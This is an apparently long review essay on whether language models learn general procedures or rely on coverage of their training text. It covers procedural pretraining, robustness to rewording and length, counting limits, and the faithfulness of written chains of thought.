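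Both groups of models later read billions of tokens of text, so a first stage of text mostly taught them early what they would have learned anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a token of automata teaches ten times as much as a token of text. The automata added something that models are slow to learn from text, which Lee and colleagues think was the ability to infer a rule from the context. They looked for *induction heads*, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. After the automata stage, networks had 22 times as many heads that did the finding step as networks with random weights had.

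Even simpler data can teach a particular skill. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained small transformers on sequences like these:

| Data | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ([{}]) | Close the bracket that opened most recently |
| Brackets without nesting | ([{])} | Close every bracket, in any order |
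| Stack | 123P → 21 | "P" removes the last item; list the rest from the top |
| Set | 122 → 12 | Drop repeated items |

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, tested two-layer networks on a recall task. The input was a list of 30 markers, each paired with a value, followed by one of the markers again, and the network had to give that marker's value. Networks trained only on this task were right about 10% of the time, while networks first trained on nested brackets were right 98% of the time. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the sequences used in the first stage. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but changes their positions, also removed most of the benefit, so the size of the weights alone does not explain it.

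Brackets without nesting didn't improve recall. One plausible reason is that a nested sequence allows only one correct closing bracket, so the network has to look back for the matching opening bracket, while without nesting it only has to count the brackets still open. Shinnick and colleagues say they have no explanation from first principles. Other rules helped with other skills; for example, a one-dimensional automaton raised accuracy on addition with reversed digits from 76.4% to 91.0% but didn't improve recall. The networks seem to have learned particular skills rather than a single general one, as with the separate methods for slopes and equations in the influence study.

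Jiang and colleagues then moved to ordinary pretraining data. A model first trained on just 2.1 million tokens of simple list operations, such as removing repeats, needed 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model trained without them. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics exercises, which needed more procedural tokens. Models of up to 1.3 billion weights also benefited. Savings like these can overstate the benefit, because loss falls slowly late in training and a slightly better start can save many tokens. In Lee's largest run, a 1.6-fold speed-up corresponded to a 6% drop in perplexity.

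The two groups disagree about which part of the network holds the benefit of training on procedural data. For ordinary text, Lee and colleagues found it mainly in the attention layers, and the model did better without what the other layers had learned from the automata. Jiang and colleagues found that those other layers were more useful for prose, and attention for code. Both findings could be right, since the groups used different procedural data, but researchers have not yet agreed on what transfers.

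Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model on formal proofs, reasoning that brackets and sorting capture little of what language can express. Their program generates each proof backwards from its conclusion, using a library of 247 inference rules. From "Q or P", for example, it can produce the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The model gets the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and has to predict the next step. They also included copies of each proof with the symbols renamed, so that the model couldn't rely on particular letters.

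Cheng and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model on 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks in areas such as word forms and reading comprehension, against 77.3% for a model that started with text. The choice of tasks somewhat favours the proofs, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%, which would have excluded any task on which only the ordinary model did so. Starting with list operations like those that had worked for Jiang and colleagues brought no gain on these tasks (76.8%).

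Proofs lowered perplexity by less than 1% and made almost no difference on a standard test of grammar. The length of training may partly explain this. Cheng's model was trained on roughly 400 tokens per weight, while Lee's largest was trained on about 33, and a better start should matter less as training goes on. But Lee and colleagues did not see the benefit shrink during their run.

### A better start or a replacement for text?

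Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained models first on artificial grammars, one-dimensional automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on a small corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music, grammars and the simpler automata lowered the loss most, and the best of them cut the number of tokens needed to match an ordinary model by about 40%. But none reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. The simpler automata came closest, with a gain of 0.4 percentage points on tasks without fine-tuning (95% interval −0.2 to 1.1).

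The contrast with the other studies is smaller than it first appears. Even a first stage of English Wikipedia raised those scores by only 1.2 points, so the tests could hardly have detected a benefit a third as large. Lee and colleagues found the largest gain in reasoning, which these tests mostly don't measure. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat lower loss as proof of greater ability.

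The two studies also disagree on whether procedural data is better than more text. Lee and colleagues found that data from automata beat web text, while Veitsman and colleagues found that English Wikipedia beat every other kind of data by a wide margin. The most likely reason is that the models were then trained on different amounts of text. Extra text helps a model more when it will later train on a small corpus than when it will train on billions of tokens.

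Some of the benefit may not come from structure. Veitsman and colleagues found that even random numbers lowered the loss slightly, and Shinnick and colleagues found that shuffled weights kept part of the benefit for predicting text, though not for recall. The first stage may help partly just by leaving the weights at sizes that are easier to train. Veitsman and colleagues also found no difference between an artificial grammar with Zipfian word frequencies and one with equal frequencies. This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' findings, because both models were later trained on real text, which has Zipfian frequencies.

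Apart from the image models and the small networks that practised recall and arithmetic, nearly all the models in these procedural experiments later trained on ordinary text or code. The experiments therefore test a better start for learning language, not a substitute for it. No sequence of automata could teach a model that Paris is the capital of France. Lee and colleagues hope that developers will eventually pretrain entirely on synthetic data and add a limited amount of text for meaning. But in their tests with ten or more cell states, adding more automata helped only up to a point.

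These results support a weaker form of the language view than Barenholtz's. Copying, matching and inferring a rule are useful for predicting text, and models can begin to learn these skills from procedurally generated sequences. Text provides practice in the same skills and also contains the facts and vocabulary that people want a model to have. The results are also hard to explain on the coverage view, because training on random bracket sequences helps even though users hardly ever ask about them. Defenders of that view could reply that procedural data only speeds up learning, and that the broad abilities still come from wide coverage of text. A model with broad abilities that had been trained on a lot of procedural data and very little text would be evidence against that reply, but nobody has built one.

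### Does the data set the order in which skills appear?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, proposed that models trained on different corpora share an *implicit curriculum*, in which simple skills come before the combinations that use them. If abilities simply reflected what is in the corpus, these models might be expected to acquire skills in different orders. The team wrote 91 small tasks, from copying a word or naming a country's capital to combinations such as changing "run" to "running" and then to "RUNNING". They tested models from four families at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

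Every model learned to copy early. Changes between capital and small letters followed, then changes of word form, then translation and the harder combinations. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

The most useful pair is Amber and Crystal, two models of 7 billion weights from the same project. Amber's training data was mainly prose, while Crystal's emphasised code, but their orders correlated at 0.87. Size seems to have mattered more than this difference in data, since the orders for two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 13 billion weights, correlated at only 0.72.

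The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined success as reaching a given fraction of a model's own best score, instead of a fixed accuracy. They argue that the fixed standard is better because a weak model can come close to its own low best score very early. Their method also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which could raise the correlation between two models that failed at the same tasks.

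Combinations mostly appeared no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases a combination appeared before at least one of its parts. In those cases, the model can't have needed to master that part first, at least in the form the test measured.

The shared order could come from the tasks, since copying is a simpler computation than translation. It could also come from the data, because all these models are trained on a great deal of ordinary text, in which copying is useful in nearly every document and translations are rare. Liu and colleagues compared existing models without changing any corpus, so they can't separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues came closer to separating them, using tasks from the same collection. When trained on proofs first, their model reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text, so the data in a first stage can change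 when skills appear. To test whether data can also change their order, researchers would have to make one skill rarer or more common in the training text and leave the rest unchanged.

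## Do abilities survive changes of wording, format and length?

Anyone can change the questions a model is asked, whereas changing its training data is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with commercial models. An experimenter keeps the underlying problem the same, changes its *surface form* (its wording, format or symbols), and measures how far accuracy drops. Other versions of the test make the right answer less likely as a piece of text, or make the problem longer.

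The procedure view predicts little change between versions, and the coverage view predicts a large drop on unfamiliar ones. But a drop can have other causes. Rewording may make a question harder or even change its answer, and a longer problem has more steps at which to slip. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

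qⁿ

With q = 0.999, the chance is 0.97 for 31 steps, 0.77 for 255 and 0.36 for 1,023. The procedure view therefore allows for a gradual decline with length, but a sudden collapse needs another explanation.

### Likely answers and common tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predicted such drops from the training objective. They reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common online and when the input or the right answer is high-probability text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They compare this effect to back pain in people, whose spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

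They tested five models on 11 tasks. One was decoding a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, for example, turns HELLO into URYYB. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| What varied | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Probability of the answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
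| Probability of the input | Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Frequency of the task | Translate into a common or rare form of Pig Latin (a children's word game) | 42% | 23% |

A little probability theory helps to interpret the cipher result. Let c be the coded text, s the right sentence and w a wrong one. A system that is unsure of its decoding should compare the two sentences by

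P(s | c) / P(w | c) = [P(c | s) / P(c | w)] × [P(s) / P(w)]

The ratio of P(c | s) to P(c | w) measures how much more probable the coded letters c are given the right sentence s than given the wrong sentence w. The ratio of P(s) to P(w) measures how much likelier the right sentence is as English. If the first ratio is 20 to 1 but the wrong sentence is 100 times as likely as English, the wrong sentence is five times as probable overall. An exact decoder would never make this error, because its P(c | w) would be zero.

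GPT-4 was therefore not an exact decoder, but it decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences, which it could hardly have done by guessing at plausible English. The result suggests an unreliable decoding procedure that favors familiar text when the answer is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them. Most of their prompts didn't ask for a chain of thought.

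Reasoning models closed part of the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was about as accurate on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. A difference reappeared on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

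On the cipher, o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but the effect of answer probability was no smaller. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, a gap of 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38. The model also wrote more tokens when the answer was unlikely. This is weaker evidence that it wasn't following a procedure, since a person who had decoded a bizarre sentence would probably check it again.

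Better instructions can help with rare tasks too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating a task's instructions automatically. The method raised accuracy more on uncommon cipher shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could carry out the procedure but didn't reliably find it on their own. All of these results come from models that are now old, so the gap between common and rare tasks could be much smaller in current models.

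### Familiar sentences and familiar facts

A question can also look familiar because of its grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question makes no sense but has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, so facts about countries always appeared in one pattern and facts about artistic genres in another. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern used for another kind of fact. The table gives the largest model's accuracy. The Paris sentences illustrate each type of change, but the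 real test sentences were vaguer.

| Change to the wording | Illustration | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

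Changing the pattern cut accuracy by more than half, although the facts were the same. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Smaller models gave similar results, so size helped little. But the model usually failed when the words were random, so the Paris example is not typical of the experiment. The pattern also perfectly predicted the kind of fact in the training data. The experiment shows that models will use such a clue when they have one, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary text provides one.

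Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned. On a test of whether a tweet is positive or negative, with synonyms substituted into the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 with familiar sentence patterns to 0.36 with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 1.00 to 0.44. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A prompt that is easy for any reason will tend to stay easy when a few words change, so this method would produce a gap even in a model unaffected by sentence patterns. Several scores also look like fractions of six or eight, which suggests the test used very few prompts.

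Rewording a well-known benchmark tests for *contamination*, the presence of the benchmark's questions in the training text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU. One version described key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, with drops of 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

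This is weak evidence. With 100 questions, a single model's score is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on ordinary paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test probably failed to record its answers properly. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives a different average drop, 11.5 points. Legal and ethical questions often depend on exact wording, so a rewritten version may have a different correct answer.

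Reddy and Karmakar attribute the drop to contamination. In a larger sample of 513 questions, they found both overlapping text and the correct answer online for 13.8%. But the rate was highest in science and mathematics, and rewording the mathematics questions lowered scores by only 5.1 points. They also hid one wrong option and asked the models to supply it, and the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. That is better evidence that the models had seen some of the questions, although some wrong options are easy to guess from the others.

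A more careful design keeps a question's wording and reasoning steps the same but changes the facts it depends on. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gives models a database with familiar values, then the same database with unfamiliar ones, as if a table listed Lyon as the capital of France. Models mostly coped when they only had to read one cell. When they had to combine tables or reason for longer, they tended to answer from what they had learned in training. At the second level of difficulty, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell by 20 points and that of Gemma-4-E2B-it by 32. Both are small models, and stronger ones did better, but a gap remained.

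This result fits the odds calculation for the cipher. Each extra step adds some doubt, and more doubt gives the familiar answer more influence.

### Defining a concept and using it

Questions can also test the same knowledge through different tasks. Textbooks and websites are full of definitions, so a model could learn to produce a good definition without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme.

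Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples. They call the failure rate on these tasks the *potemkin rate*, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. It averaged 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

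The figure of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27% of the time on recognition, because the researchers doubled that error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models were wrong more often, on 40% of tasks, when asked to produce an example. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, did no better at this than most of the others.

The argument depends on a claim about people. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every f in F,

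if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model may hold interpretations outside F, so the same answers are weaker evidence that it understands. This is why an exam designed for people can mislead when a model takes it. But Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a correct definition is a keystone. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in an unfamiliar game, so definitions may not be a keystone for people. Some of the examples also called for judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias, and even experts would disagree about a few of those.

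A model can also score highly by using shortcuts. Quanta Magazine describes the Santa Fe Institute's visual puzzles as carefully designed, yet reasoning models could solve them this way. Suppose a set of puzzles is meant to test the idea of "inside", but the shape inside is always the smallest. A model that picks the smallest shape gets full marks, and only a version with a large shape inside would reveal the shortcut. A test therefore needs variations chosen to break likely shortcuts, as well as ones that look different.

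### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, is the best-known test of length. It uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

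The researchers tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size the accuracy of all the models fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 or 255 moves. Near the collapse, the models began to write less reasoning text, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

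Random slips don't explain this well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, its error rate was about 0.17% per move. At that rate, it would solve eight disks in 66% of attempts, and its first mistake would come after about 600 moves on average. With eight disks, its first mistake actually came after about 40 moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few larger versions of that puzzle because they are rare on the web. Limited coverage in the training data is a reasonable explanation, but the number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating rule, while River Crossing requires the solver to check who is with whom on every trip.

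*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests counted a failure to write out a long answer as a failure to reason. The models had to write out every move, and the prompt told them to include complete lists of moves while they explored solutions. At roughly ten tokens a move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, so writing the list twice would exceed the limit of 64,000. The comment also objected that some puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people.

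Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper drops towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. Neither change affects the main result, because the collapse came at much smaller sizes. The list for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched off, and it still collapsed. (That rules out unlucky draws, but a model can also be wrong about which token is best.)

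The comment's proposal to accept solutions in other forms is harder to judge. For example, a model could answer with a short program that prints the moves for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one might show only recall. Both arguments have merit. Listing 255 moves tests whether a model can carry out a procedure, while writing a program tests whether it can state one. A model might be able to do either without the other.

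Sébastien Bubeck claims that models since GPT-5.5 don't have this problem, but Quanta Magazine gives no data for the claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The claim is plausible because reasoning models have improved so much since early 2025. A rerun would be convincing only if it included unfamiliar puzzles, because the Apple puzzles and their solutions have been widely available online since the paper appeared.

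### Losing count

Counting identical letters needs no knowledge of the world, and the same short rule works at every length. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the items in strings such as "a, a, a" without using tools. They define a model's *counting capacity* as the length at which it no longer gives the exact number most of the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Between the oldest and newest models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about 80-fold.

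The way they fail is informative. Suppose a model had a fixed chance of slipping on each item, and was right half the time at length τ. Its accuracy at length n would then be

0.5^(n/τ)

For τ = 50, that is a slow decline from 80% at 16 items to 20% at 116. In the actual results, the same fall typically spanned only about a tenth of the model's capacity, or five items for a capacity of 50. A model that added one for each item and occasionally missed one would not fail so abruptly. Models seem more likely to track the count in some internal form with a limited range.

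Past that range, many wrong answers are round numbers, as expected if the models then guess a likely number. Other mistakes look much more like the result of a faulty procedure. On counts beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often short by exactly 100. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, on strings of up to 479 items. The model evidently counted the units correctly and made its error in the hundreds.

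The choice of symbol also affected how far models could count, which it wouldn't if they counted in a fully abstract way. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. But across 16 models and 11 choices of symbol, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in counting capacity, and the choice of symbol explained only 6%.

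Turning on chain of thought made no difference to the median counting capacity of 77 models that can run with or without it, even though they typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. But when models had to follow four objects through a series of swaps, it raised the length they could handle by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a model can write down. The note "The ball is in box 3 after the fourth swap" refers to a particular place in the text, but "37 so far" is no use if nothing distinguishes the 37th letter from the 38th.

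An earlier version of *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability* concluded that all models lack open-ended logical generalization. The current version is more cautious and says that counting has not been shown to be necessary or sufficient for longer practical work. But it reports a correlation of 0.74 between counting capacity and the length of task a model can complete, after controlling for general ability. The correlation covers only 24 models, and the researchers found it by searching through 66 benchmarks, so it needs to be replicated on other models.

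The same kind of limit appears with pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could count dots reliably up to about 150, while a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could do so only up to 6. The researchers also had models mark each object as they counted it. Qwen counted its marks well, and its final number matched them 95% of the time, but it placed them badly. For every 100 objects, it left 47 unmarked and put 45 marks where there was nothing.

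### Newer models and human controls

Newer reasoning models have largely overcome their weakness on rare tasks, at least on easy problems, and they can follow much longer sequences when they can write down their place. Models from 2026 still have limits on silent counting and still tend to fall back on familiar facts. The studies of sentence patterns and potemkin understanding tested older models, so they don't show whether current models still have those weaknesses.

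This pattern suggests that models have procedures that work over a limited range, and that they fall back on likely text when those procedures don't give a clear answer. It doesn't fit the simplest form of either the procedure view or the coverage view. A chain of thought shouldn't help so much with arbitrary swaps of objects if models only continued familiar text, and a change of punctuation shouldn't remove most of Claude Sonnet 5's ability to count if models had fully general procedures. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could describe the fallback quite well.

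It is also unclear how much of this is peculiar to models. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink alcohol. So people who reason by general procedures are also sensitive to surface form. Reddy and Karmakar write that a model that relied purely on reasoning would show no drop in performance when a question is reworded, but people might not meet that standard.

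Dai and Fan tested no people either. They rightly say that a person with a pencil can count without limit, but that person can cross off each letter, and the models couldn't mark the text. A fairer comparison would be with people counting 300 identical letters on a screen without pointing. Many would probably lose their place, though perhaps not at such a sharply defined length.

Human scores can change how we interpret a drop in model scores. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. People did better on the 2025 exam, so it was probably not harder. More likely, some of the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

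## Is the written reasoning a record that can be checked?

Rewording a question can show where a model's method fails, but not what the method is. A chain of thought looks like a more direct source, because the model seems to have written its method down. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, among one year's papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, almost a quarter also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Whether that reading is right matters for the procedure view, because written steps can extend a model's narrow procedures only if the model uses them.

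### Four properties that come apart

A chain of thought *helps* if the model is right more often with it than without it. Its steps are *causal* if changing their content would change the answer. It is *faithful* if it describes what led the model to the answer. It is *valid* if its steps are correct and support the answer, which someone can check without knowing anything about the model.

Suppose a model has to say whether 391 is prime. (It isn't, because 17 × 23 = 391.) In some prompts, a professor offers an opinion. Each of these imaginary cases has one of the properties and lacks the other three:

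| Property | What the model writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | A row of dots, then "not prime" | Dots make the model right more often, but any other filler would work as well |
| Causal | "17 × 23 = 381, so 17 is not a factor", then "prime" | The slip caused a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have avoided. The professor's mistaken opinion led to the slip, and the text doesn't mention it |
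| Faithful | "The professor says it is prime, so it is", then "prime" | This is the real reason, but the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything |
| Valid | "17 × 23 = 391", then "not prime" | The model copied the professor's correct opinion and would have done so whatever it wrote |

The last case is the most deceptive, since a reader who checks the multiplication will find nothing wrong.

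### Traces that help without being relevant

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that real models can behave like the first case. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million weights, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of short numbers add up to zero, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the tens digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, as do the units digits, so both columns end in 0. A chain of thought for this puzzle lists the sum of every pair (11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90), then checks whether another number on the list cancels one of those sums. Here 10 cancels 90.

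On lists of 12 numbers, the model was right every time when it wrote dots in place of the sums. A model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Each dot gives the network one more position at which to compute, so it can add 01 and 10 at one position and 73 and 27 at another.

Dots can't replace every chain of thought. The network processes all the dots in parallel, through the same fixed number of layers, whereas a written result becomes new input for the next step. Dots are therefore useful for many small calculations that don't depend on each other, but much less useful for a long calculation in which each step needs the one before. Learning to use dots was also hard. The model used them well only when half its training examples wrote out the pair sums. When trained on dots alone, it reached only about 71% accuracy. Commercial models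 of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) showed the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 a few examples with filler in the prompt, then asked questions with filler before the answer. One task was a chain of equations. In a simplified version, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to give 3da − 79. It must first find that da is 81 to get the answer, 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 percentage points.

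A reader can't learn anything about the calculation from the filler dots, but it leaves traces inside the network. Brauer and colleagues translated the internal vectors at the dots' positions into candidate words and numbers, then had a language model pick out the likely intermediate values. This method recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, the vectors usually contained both facts but not their sum, so the researchers could see which step had failed.

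They also compared dots with ordinary written steps. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. The written steps here followed the calculation as it happened, whereas Kambhampati compares intermediate text to mumbling that jogs the memory. But the examples in the prompt had taught the model a fixed format, and a long trace in the model's own style might be less orderly.

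Kambhampati's group has the strongest evidence that a trace doesn't need to be relevant to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find routes through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. They trained some models on only the mazes and routes, and others also on a record of the A* search algorithm solving each maze, which lists every square the algorithm checks. For a third set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze was paired with the record from a different maze.

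On mazes of narrow corridors, models trained on routes alone found a correct route 10% of the time. Adding the right records raised this to 80%, and adding the wrong ones raised it to 83%. On grids with randomly placed walls, models trained with the wrong records did far better than those trained with the right ones, at 89% against 56%.

Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a record. When models trained on the right records found a correct route through a corridor maze, 98% of the records they wrote were valid. A separate test found only 52% valid for mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. On the grids with random walls, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the route raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the validity of the records from 81% to 43%. The checker is strict, since one bad line invalidates a record thousands of tokens long,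 and a person can also make a small mistake and still find the exit. Even so, a correct route was poor evidence that the search written before it was sound.

The experiment with shuffled records shows that a record can help a model without being relevant to the problem, but it doesn't show that relevant records go unused. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the records that the models were trained on, and did not replace a trained model's records while it was working. A model trained only on irrelevant records would not learn to rely on their content, and may use them as a longer and more varied row of dots. A model trained on relevant records could still depend on them. Accuracy also dipped when only some of the records were wrong, then recovered as the share grew, which suggests that models adapt to whichever kind of record is more common in their training data.

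Even relevant and correct traces can lower a model's accuracy. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in formal logic are true. Some models learned to write a proof before the verdict, and others to give only the verdict. The researchers trained them on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped on broad families of statements, which vary a lot but mostly need few steps. It lowered one model's accuracy by 50 percentage points on a narrow family with very long proofs, based on the principle that ten pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only nine holes.

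Many of those failures were proofs that never ended. In the Kempner Institute's summary, also called *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar suggest that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer. A narrow family may also have telltale features that let a model guess the verdict without a proof, which would make the models that answered directly look more capable than they are. The models copied a fixed style of proof, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own through reinforcement learning.

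### Changing one step at a time

To find out whether a model uses a particular step, researchers can change that step and see what happens to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this by slightly altering the numbers in a step, then cutting the trace off and asking for the final result. They compared the probability of the model's original answer with and without the change. A step can look unimportant merely because the surrounding text contains the same information, so they repeated the test with the earlier steps altered as well. The step's score is

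½ (|N| + |S|)

where N is the difference in probability when the earlier steps are intact and S is the difference when they are altered.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were self-checks, where the model appeared to verify its work but would have given the same answer if the check had come out differently. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

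The method probably undercounts useful steps, especially early ones. Suppose a model first decides to place a triangle on a coordinate grid, and this leads to the solution two pages later. If the experimenter cuts the trace off right after the decision, the model can't answer yet, so changing the decision makes little difference to the probability of the right answer. Later steps did tend to score higher.

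Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let the model continue instead. They stopped at each step, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in the model's original answer. The importance of a step is then

P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, but this had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its correct final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader could hardly have known which self-check mattered. Language models trained to pick out the important steps did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one.

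Du and colleagues studied small models and found that, on the hardest competition problems, nearly every trace had at least one step that clearly changed the outcome. Such steps were much rarer on easy school problems, where the model would probably have reached the same answer anyway.

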